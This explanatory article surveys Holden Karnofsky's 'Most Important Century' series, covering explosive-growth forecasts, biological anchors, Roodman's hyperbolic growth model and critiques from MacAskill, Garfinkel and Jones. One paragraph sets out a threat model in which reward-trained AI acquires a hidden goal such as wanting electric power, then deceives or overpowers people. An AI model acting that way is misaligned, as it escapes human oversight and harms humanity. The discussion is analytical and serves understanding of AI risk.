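# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and its forecast of explosive growth

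## What the series argues

*The Most Important Century* is a series of posts that Holden Karnofsky published in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. He argues that AI may take over the work of scientific discovery this century, that the world economy would then grow far faster than it ever has, and that the outcome could determine what civilization looks like for billions of years. Open Philanthropy's staff had written much of the research behind this view in long technical reports, and the organization was making large decisions based on it before anyone had set out the whole case in public. Karnofsky said he wrote the series because the possibility got too little attention and investment. He hoped to change that or to attract criticism that would change his mind.

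Karnofsky argues that two developments have "a good chance" of happening. First, humans "as we know them" will stop being the main force in world events during this century, so people alive now have the last chance to shape the transition. Second, whatever takes their place will build very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He does not predict whether the result would be good or bad.

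### Steady growth and explosive growth

Much of the argument concerns gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Growth by the same percentage every year is exponential, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace, GWP doubles about every 23 years.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. If Y is GWP, exponential growth follows dY/dt = sY, where s is a constant, and hyperbolic growth follows dY/dt = sY^(1+B), where B is a positive number called the scale effect. If B is 1, an economy's growth rate doubles each time its output doubles. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Mathematically, output reaches infinity at a definite date. No real economy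 can do that, so the equation must stop holding at some point, but output could become enormous before then.

"Explosive growth" is a more modest term that means GWP growing by more than 30% a year, a threshold Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used in a report on the subject. At that rate the world economy doubles in under three years.

### Why every view of the future is "wild"

Karnofsky was skeptical of these ideas for years, mainly because they place the present at such a special point in history. He therefore begins with this objection and argues that it applies to every view of the long-run future.

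Humans or their descendants seem likely to be able to settle the galaxy eventually, and nobody else appears to have done so in the universe's 13.8 billion years. Even if the technology is 500 or 100,000 years away, people now alive are very near the start of that settlement on the galaxy's timescale. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the difference between 100,000 years and this century is less than a pixel wide. Settlement may also never happen, because space travel proves too hard, nobody wants it, or humanity dies out first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%, but he finds near-certainty in them hard to defend because it requires great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of every future generation.

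This weakens the instinct to dismiss the thesis unheard, but does little else. A period of 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries, and nothing so far shows that the present one is special. A critic who had joined a research program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made this point in *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, arguing that if it hardly matters in which of the next thousand centuries the technology arrives, there is not yet any reason to single out this one.

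### The Duplicator

A feedback loop could turn "eventually" into "soon", and Karnofsky explains it with a machine borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The Duplicator instantly copies anyone who steps inside. The copy is an adult with the same memories and skills, whereas a clone would start life as a baby. Each copy costs something to make, but there is no limit on the number. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run all the experiments she has no time for, and others could take up physics and computer science.

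In standard economic models, output depends on labor, capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else that is not labor) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labor and capital yields. People supply the labor and also come up with the ideas that raise productivity. If higher output then leads to more people, they come up with more ideas, which raise output further. Under plausible assumptions, this feedback loop makes growth accelerate. New ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first, so one of these assumptions is that the population grows faster than the difficulty does.

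Karnofsky also uses this loop to explain history on Cold Takes. For thousands of years, extra output supported a larger population and growth sped up, a pattern that Open Philanthropy's David Roodman has modeled and other researchers dispute. During the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link between output and population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. A Duplicator would restore the link. An economy that has recently doubled every few decades might then double every year or every month, until it ran short of energy or atoms.

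The conclusion depends on people being the scarcest input. If something else ran short first, such as laboratory time, each extra copy of Doudna would add less than the one before.

### Digital people, lock-in and PASTA

The series describes two technologies that could have the same effect as the Duplicator. One is digital people, which are simulations of human minds detailed enough to be as conscious as the originals. A computer could copy them at will and run them at different speeds.

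Digital people also support the second half of the thesis because they could make lock-in possible, a state in which a civilization's values or rulers can no longer change. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky asks why no emperor has ever kept a society unchanged for good. Rulers age and die, new generations replace old ones, no government can watch everybody, and droughts and shortages disrupt plans. Digital people need not age, and whoever controls the server they live on can monitor all of them. Error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and reversing any change, might then hold a society steady for billions of years. A virtual world could even be programmed to reset whenever the official religion began to decline.

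The other technology, which Karnofsky expects sooner, is a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* presents PASTA as one kind of transformative AI, which it defines as AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. PASTA could be many systems working together, with some writing papers, some checking them for errors and some managing the rest, and it need not match humans at everything. Computers in 2021 already helped with research, but the pace still depended on a slowly growing number of human researchers. PASTA would remove that limit, because AI that can do research can also find cheaper ways to make more of itself. New ideas would then lead to more output, more output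 to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas.

The definition does not specify how much faster science must become. An early reader objected that "speed up" could mean a slight gain or a thousandfold one, and that science might go from 90% to 99% automated over many years at familiar growth rates. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also imprecise. By the reader's figures, the world economy not quite tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so one could argue that ordinary software has already met the standard. Karnofsky answered that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than ever before, but granted that the series does not tightly prove this. The forecast of explosive growth therefore needs an argument about speed as well as a forecast of when AI can do the work of scientists.

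PASTA could also go wrong, and one candidate for the "main force" that succeeds humanity is misaligned AI, which has goals that conflict with human ones. The danger arises because developers train such systems by rewarding a neural network for good results over many trials, and they cannot read its aims from the numbers inside it. Suppose a system scores well whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology often has that effect. It might come to want electric power for its own sake, and nobody would notice until it was strong enough to act on that goal. Karnofsky compares this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced many who care more about status or pleasure. Such systems might deceive or overpower people, and would then control the civilization that spread through the galaxy.

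### The dates, and biological anchors

Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he warned that people might not be able to tell that it is approaching from how impressive AI systems look. He compared this to heating a pan of water, which can warm from 21°C to 66°C without bubbling, so a thermometer gives better warning of boiling than the surface does.

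Karnofsky measured progress toward transformative AI by computing power. He took the threshold from biological anchors, a method by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimates when somebody could afford to train an AI model as capable as a human brain on the hardest tasks that humans do. *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* explains the calculation.

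Cotra first estimated how large a transformative model would need to be. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and she counted each as one parameter, an adjustable number in a neural network. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was among the largest when Karnofsky wrote, had 175 billion parameters, well under 1% of the brain's total. She assumed the model would need to be about ten times the size of the brain, to allow for brains being better designed than software.

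She then considered how the task affects the computation needed for training. A network learns from a huge number of attempts, and an attempt at writing a scientific paper uses far more computation than an attempt at telling a cat from a dog. Technical reviewers disputed this step more than any other, because long tasks may break down into short ones. For example, a model that can write a good next sentence can produce an essay one sentence at a time.

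The cost of training a model depends on its size and the task it has to learn. For a model ten times the size of a brain, learning from attempts that each take days, weeks or months of thought, the cost in 2021 was around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that better hardware and software would make computation cheaper, while AI companies' budgets for training large models would grow to $1 trillion and beyond. Her forecast date is when those budgets would cover the cost. A cruder calculation than hers shows roughly how long that could take. With a budget of $1 trillion, the cost has to fall by a factor of a million. That requires about twenty halvings, or forty years if the cost halves every two years.

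She repeated the calculation under many assumptions. The most extreme assumed that developers would need to replay evolution, using as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. Even that assumption gave about a 50% chance by 2100. The combined estimate was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Karnofsky's later numbers are close to Cotra's but somewhat lower. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most criticisms of her method. The method assumes that transformative AI will come from one giant training run and that computing power is the only obstacle, and he expects neither to be true. He thinks AI will more likely improve piece by piece as it spreads through the economy, helped by new designs and new data. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature,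 Cotra's method leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year. Karnofsky uses it to estimate when computing power would be so plentiful that people should be surprised if no one had yet built transformative AI. He would be "mildly surprised" if it had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because the claim is so unusual.

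The table shows Karnofsky's numbers and the range of other people's answers he could sympathize with, alongside the spread of Cotra's estimates reported in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky | Range he could sympathize with | Cotra, conservative | Cotra, best guess | Cotra, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | 10–50% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
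| 2060 | about 50% | 25–75% | – | – | – |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Even odds reached in | about 2060 | – | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's conservative estimate for 2036 is below 10%, which Karnofsky treats as the lowest probability a reasonable person could give. His minimum therefore depends partly on a judgment outside the model, that profits from early AI products would pay for faster progress. The one other source of support he cited was a 2017 survey in which 352 AI researchers gave almost the same probabilities for machines that outperform human workers at every task. The survey is weak support, because its median date for such machines was about 2061, but a different group asked about the automation of all occupations, which ought to follow soon after, gave a median of about 2138.

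The Bio Anchors method has since erred by forecasting too late a date for transformative AI, the direction of error Karnofsky thought more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and most discussion now centers on dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. An early arrival would be stronger evidence against a point forecast than against the claim that it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060.

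### The objection from special times

The philosopher William MacAskill had already argued against claims of this kind, first in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then at greater length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He was responding to earlier writers, chiefly the philosopher Derek Parfit, and he thanked Karnofsky for his influence on the essay.

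MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then instead of investing it for later. He asks us to reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising the chance from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is ten million times more likely if we are among those million people than if we are not. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance gives a factor of about three, and the case for AI as the turning point consists of informal arguments.

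He also calls the claim "fishy". People should suspect reasoning that puts them at the center of history, just as they should suspect the shuffle if they deal a shuffled deck and every card comes out in perfect order.

In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky gives his thesis a probability of 15–30%, depending on how much of it has to hold. The range roughly follows from three probabilities: two thirds that transformative AI arrives by 2100, at least one half that humans then soon stop being the main force in events, and at least one half that their successors can build a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying the first two gives about 33% for the first part of the thesis, and including the third gives about 17% for both parts.

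Karnofsky accepts that a century picked at random from billions of years would have less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important. But he argues that a galaxy-wide civilization has to start at some point, and that the start should come early. If it will probably start within the next 100,000 years, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one when it does. By his own count, that is still about a hundred times too low to support his claim, so he also cites other unusual features of the present, such as very fast growth and the fact that serious work on AI began only in the 1950s.

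The increase to one in 1,000 looks sound, and MacAskill's own concessions imply the same figure. He calls rapid growth the strongest argument against his view, because a world that invents quickly is more likely to find a decisive technology. He writes that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least 10% to the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, 10% comes to one in 1,000 for each century.

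In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen disputes the tiny starting probability on different grounds. The claim MacAskill tests assumes a vast future population, while many people who think the present is critical believe that humanity may soon die out. Mogensen shows that the right starting probability is the average of 1/N over all possible population sizes N, counted in millions, and that small populations contribute most to this average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the starting probability is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. This only partly helps Karnofsky, because the second half of his thesis predicts the enormous future population that makes the starting probability small.

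Getting from one in 1,000 to 15–30% takes evidence with a strength of roughly 180 to 430 on MacAskill's scale, where 100 counts as decisive. A list of ways the century is unusual will not provide it because, as the critic in *The wild and wacky claims* objects, a special feature raises the odds only if something connects it to the arrival of transformative AI. The best connection Karnofsky offers is an Open Philanthropy report that considers almost only how long people have worked on AI, how much effort they have put in and that they had not yet succeeded. From those facts alone, the report estimates an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, because the field is young and investment is rising fast. Replacing the two thirds in Karnofsky's multiplication with 20% gives 5–10%, which is close to his range.

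So a reader who starts from the history of AI research needs little further evidence to accept the forecast, far less than one who starts by treating this century as one of many. The first starting point seems better for estimating when the technology will arrive, because it uses more of what people know. It doesn't help with the two later steps, from transformative AI to a world no longer run by humans and from there to a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Karnofsky gives each of these steps a probability of "at least 50%" based largely on his own judgment, so MacAskill's suspicion of grand conclusions still mostly applies to them.

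MacAskill's second argument is that people's ability to do good has grown with their knowledge and should keep growing, so altruists should save their money for wiser successors. This argument fails if the decisive change comes before those successors can act, so it also depends on when that change comes.

### The weak points Karnofsky conceded

After the main posts drew criticism, Karnofsky named two weak points, the lesser of which was lock-in. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report to support it. Technology might end old age and disorder within a society, but rival societies could still attack one another, which would keep the world changing. He conjectured that lock-in might still happen if the first to build PASTA gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if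 settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. A later document, *AGI and lock-in*, argues more fully that a civilization could stabilize many features of its society for millions or trillions of years, with early events deciding which ones. If lock-in proves impossible, the second half of the thesis loses its main support, but the first half, the handover from humans to something else, does not depend on it.

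Karnofsky considered the assumption of full automation the more serious problem. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he imagines AI that can do 99% of the work of science. It might design experiments that only people can run, or run them and then wait for a regulator's approval. The last 1% would become a bottleneck that nobody could speed up, and growth might rise far less than the series implies. Even with complete automation, AI systems might have to wait for slow experiments to finish.

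Karnofsky replied that a few industries might be enough for explosive growth. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes could expand energy, materials and computing power in a feedback loop, whatever happened in the rest of the economy. But these are all physical products that have to be built and tested, so his reply narrows where bottlenecks could appear without ruling them out. He acknowledged that he had not demonstrated the point and hoped someone would eventually examine it more closely.

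## Evidence from the history of economic growth

The series presents explosive growth as the return of an old pattern, in which the economy grew faster as it became larger. Karnofsky relied on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language article by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy. The full analysis is in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which he posted to a preprint server in May 2026.

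### Roodman's model

Roodman compiled estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 he had estimates of average income only for 1 CE and 1000 CE, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Because the oldest figures are uncertain, he gave them about a third as much weight as modern ones.

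The core of the model is the equation for hyperbolic growth, dY/dt = sY^(1+B), in which GWP grows at a rate of sY^B. From a starting value Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, at t = Y₀^(−B)/(sB), output is infinite.

Real history is much bumpier than this curve, so Roodman added random shocks. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which then affects the growth rate for a long time. Ordinary curve-fitting ignores these knock-on effects because it attaches a separate error to each data point. Roodman instead used the kind of mathematics that economists developed to price stock options, in which tiny random shocks arrive continuously and their effects build up. This method also works well with unevenly spaced data, which is useful because his first two data points are 5,000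 years apart and his last two are nine years apart. He also hoped that adding shocks would make the explosion possible rather than certain.

David Roodman's preferred estimate of B, the exponent relating the growth rate to gross world product (GWP), is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from the economy of 2019, the model's median year of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years. Other choices of data moved the median to between 2041 and 2073. Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 10^-69.

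That last number is correct only if the equation is, so it is weak evidence about the real world. When Roodman fitted the same model to world population, the chance of no explosion was even smaller, below 10^-82. Yet the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote.

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output, which would break the laws of physics, as a sign that the model no longer applies under such extreme conditions. He notes that it leaves out the time new ideas take to spread, changes in how people invest when their circumstances change, and the limited supply of energy and natural resources that production depends on. When he let production use up natural resources in a related simulation, output shot upward and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could expand enormously,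 most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

### The curve and recent growth

The fitted curve implies much faster growth in 2019 than the economy actually had. Without shocks, the growth rate today is g = sY₀^B, so the time left before the explosion is 1/(gB). With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, that is about 61 years, or around 2080 counting from 2019. For the explosion to come in 2047, only 28 years after 2019, the economy would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% in 2019, but in Roodman's own data it grew by 2.9%.

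For each period, the table compares average growth in his data with the growth rates calculated from his fitted values of s and B and the size of the economy at the start and end of the period. The calculated rates leave out shocks and depreciation.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Fitted curve, start of period | Fitted curve, end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
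| 1–1500 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.33% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

The curve captures the broad rise in growth over twelve thousand years, but it misses the slowdown after 1973. GWP became 4.6 times larger between 1973 and 2019. With a scale effect of 0.55, that increase should have more than doubled the growth rate, but growth was slower than in the previous quarter-century.

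Roodman found the same problem. For a series of dates from 1600 onward, he fitted the model to earlier data only and compared its projections with what happened next. As he reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, while output since 1990 was low compared with the projections. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. The long runs of high and then low results suggest that the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier growth and that recent decades have departed from the curve again. Newer data has also pushed the forecast back. The median explosion year was 2031 when Roodman used data up to 2000, and 2047 when he used data up to 2019.

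Slower growth does not by itself rule out an explosion this century. In the equation without shocks, growth passes 30% a year about six years before output becomes infinite, so an economy growing at 3% in 2019 would reach that rate in the mid-2070s. But this assumes that growth starts rising with output again. Karnofsky attributes the slowdown to the demographic transition, which broke the link between output and population. If he is right, the curve cannot be used to predict a date, because the timing depends on when AI or something else restores that link.

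### The dispute over the early data

The early part of the record is also in doubt. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Much of the early data is guesswork. The economist Michael Kremer made the same claim in a classic 1993 paper, and as far as Garfinkel could tell, the paper's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The most reliable datasets Garfinkel found were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim.

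Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-time change explains this at least as well as a continuous acceleration over thousands of years. On this view, history consists of a few long periods, called growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and the world moved from the farming mode to the industrial one.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. B equals 1 when the growth rate is proportional to size, but any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Evidence against B = 1 is therefore not evidence against the broader idea of accelerating growth.

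This is mathematically correct, but B is only as reliable as the data used to estimate it. Roodman tested the effect of errors by lowering all the uncertain figures together and then raising them all together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. That test would reveal the effect of a consistent bias, but not of separate errors that distort growth between one date and the next. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed to the population estimate for 1 CE, where an error of a factor of 1.5 would matter a great deal. Raising that one figure by half in Roodman's series removes the apparent speed-up in population growth after 1 CE.

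Christiano nevertheless favored continuous acceleration. He argued that if the early data cannot settle the question, people should prefer the simpler theory, and that a series of separate modes needs more adjustable parameters than one noisy curve. He added that the more reliable data since 1500 show growth rates rising over several centuries, which is hard to fit with a model where growth is constant within each mode. But those centuries contain only one great acceleration, and both sides accept that it happened. An industrial growth mode that began in a few countries and took centuries to spread would also look gradual in world totals. Christiano counts the recent slowdown as evidence against his view.

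A history of distinct growth modes is still compatible with explosive growth in the future. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modeled economic history as a sequence of such modes, each much faster than the one before. He found that if the next transition resembled earlier ones, a new mode would probably start within a century, and the world economy would then double every two weeks or less. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, a mode lasting twenty doublings, more than in any mode so far, would be over in forty years and leave the economy a million times larger. Hanson had very few past transitions to study, so his calculation is better evidence that another jump is possible than of its size or date.

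In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers how his case would change if Garfinkel were right. He calls the past data "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. If better data ruled that out, he would need a new extrapolation, and he thinks one based on Hanson's growth modes would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. His overall case would be weaker, but he thinks it would stand because it also rests on economic models in which AI that can replace human workers speeds up growth.

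Both readings of history undermine the assumption that growth must stay near its present rate, since it has changed enormously before, but they give little reason to expect the next change in this particular century.

### The population "doomsday" of 2026

A famous forecast based on the same basic equation as Roodman's has already failed. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, writes that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von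 Foerster did not expect the explosion to happen. In the paper, von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would bring population under control first.

With B equal to 1, the population doubles in half the time remaining before the explosion. In 1960 that meant doubling about every thirty years, which was close to the real rate. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the forecast, the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. It has actually grown from about 3 billion in 1960 to a little over 8 billion. A historian told Gibbs that the forecast stayed fairly accurate until about 1993 and then went wrong because people chose to have fewer children.

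A hyperbolic curve can fit two thousand years of data, predict the next thirty years fairly well, and then fail. Von Foerster's equation failed because families became smaller, and it could not have predicted when that would happen. This fits Karnofsky's account of how the old feedback loop broke, and it does not weaken his claim that AI could replace the loop. But it is a reason not to treat the fitted curve by itself as a forecast.

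*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), fits the population record again with data up to 2023. He found that the population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, tripling about every three thousand years, and that growth then accelerated slowly. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in 2030. Since 2000 it has fallen below that curve.

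These results show some acceleration before 1700, as Roodman's model requires, but also a sharp break near the start of the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel suggests. The pre-1700 results depend on the same kind of uncertain estimates that Garfinkel criticizes.

Yakovenko also predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast is much less secure than his finding that hyperbolic growth has ended. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, and in Roodman's data it grew by about 80 million in 2019. At that pace it would pass the predicted peak around 2025.

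### "This Can't Go On"

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes another historical argument, about how long even modest growth could last, which does not depend on fitting a curve to ancient data. At 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies, output doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3×10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it within 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

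He concludes that the present rate of growth must be temporary and describes three ways it could end: growth could fade into stagnation, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could explode until it reached physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them in about 20 years.

Some readers objected that people could become richer forever without using more material, because a better song or medicine may use no more atoms than a worse one.

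In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and tries to show how extreme it would have to be. He imagines one second of bliss worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and then a whole year of such seconds. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying such a year, 2% annual growth would reach that level of value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better. He admits that this does not prove endless growth impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for ten thousand more years.

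His reply is persuasive about the very long run. It also bears on the objection that we are unlikely to live in such a special time, because it implies that the economy can grow this fast for at most about 80 more centuries. If transformative AI is most likely to arrive during a period of fast growth, the chance that it arrives this century is perhaps one in 80, compared with the one in 1,000 that Karnofsky started from.

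The atoms calculation cannot show that growth will speed up before it ends, and it does not require anything dramatic to happen soon. If growth slowly declined from 2% to zero over the next several centuries, the economy would never come near the limits Karnofsky describes. To argue that growth will speed up, he returns to Roodman's curve and says that an explosion would arguably be "right on trend", although growth has been falling behind that trend for decades.

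## Evidence from the theory of growth

Historical data cannot settle whether growth could speed up again, so Karnofsky also prompted a study of what economists' models imply about AI. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether GWP growth might exceed 30% a year before 2100. He wanted to see if economics gave strong reasons to reject Cotra's dates for transformative AI, which she had defined as AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year. If growth were certain to stay near 3%, her forecast could not be right.

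Davidson concludes that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report he puts the probability at about 30%, so the 10% is best read as a minimum. In a plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he also gives at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

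These numbers are well below Cotra's 80% for transformative AI by 2100, even though her definition refers to nearly the same growth rates. Davidson's work removes a reason for dismissing Karnofsky's forecast, but it doesn't support odds as high as two in three.

### How machines could restart the loop

Economists often describe output with the equation

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.4, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 32%.

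Suppose people reinvest a share s of output in new machines. Capital then grows at a rate of sA(L/K)^(1−a), which falls as the number of machines per worker rises. In Davidson's example, a billion new laptops would make many people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion would add little because nobody would be free to use them. With a limited number of workers, only better technology can keep raising income per person.

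If machines can do everything that workers do, people can build labor like any other equipment, and the equation becomes Y = A·K. Capital then grows at a rate of sA, which no longer falls as machines accumulate. Each improvement in technology permanently raises the economy's growth rate, whereas today it only makes the economy larger.

If machines replaced every worker in a country and produced a third of their own value each year, and the country reinvested a quarter of its output, its economy would grow by about 8% a year before wear and tear. To grow by 30% a year, it would need technology 3.6 times as productive, so that the machines produced 1.2 times their own value each year. In this example, replacing every worker would not be enough for explosive growth without a good deal of further invention.

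Invention itself may get harder. A common way to describe this is

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

where R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology ends up growing at λn/β, and progress fades once the number of researchers stops rising. Davidson is about 75% confident that a model of this kind explains the steady growth of the past century. As population growth slows, the same model implies slower economic growth, which is why he takes stagnation seriously.

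If AI systems do the research, R grows along with the stock of machines. Technology then keeps improving even when β is large, because research effort is growing exponentially or faster. Better technology makes machines accumulate more quickly, which increases research further. Growth accelerates later if ideas become harder to find, but it still accelerates as long as people can build more of every input. If something like land or a rare mineral stays fixed, growth accelerates only if technology improves fast enough to make up for the shortage.

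Some evidence suggests that more people produced more ideas. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. A random ordering would match one time in 120, but larger regions may have had other advantages, and Davidson himself asks whether there is a better explanation.

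Davidson saw less support for explosive growth in forecasts and recent data. In the best survey he found, economists expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year on average until 2100, although nobody had prompted them to think about AI. William Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data up to 2014 for signs that explosive growth was approaching. Five were negative, and the other two suggested it would arrive around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but barely changed it for the second half of the century.

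### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and considered 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones replied that this ratio depends on a very uncertain starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case growth rose by about three percentage points, and there is no historical precedent for a rise of nearly thirty.

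Davidson answered by imagining two economists in 1600. One argues that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so 3% is possible. The other objects that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, and that at 3% the economy would double every 25 years, which seems crazy. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson agreed that the exact ratio was unreliable and claimed only that it should stop people from rejecting 30% growth out of hand, which seems fair.

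Jones also described what such growth would mean. At 30% a year, income per person would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years (about 700-fold if compounded exactly). Average US income today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to survive. People would have to replace equipment and infrastructure very quickly, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop them.

Davidson suggested a way to get much of this increase without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average output per person is about $10,000. Bringing everybody up to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones thought this changed the subject from inventing new technology to helping poor countries catch up. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold many of them back, and he saw no explanation of how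 AI would solve those problems. He found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. Davidson's definition sets no minimum duration, so they disagreed less about a short burst of growth than about a lasting change.

Jones's main objection was that the economy depends on whatever people are still bad at producing. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Farming was once about half of US output, but corn became so cheap that farming is now a couple of percent. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Even a brilliant AI physicist might have to wait years for somebody to build a larger particle collider.

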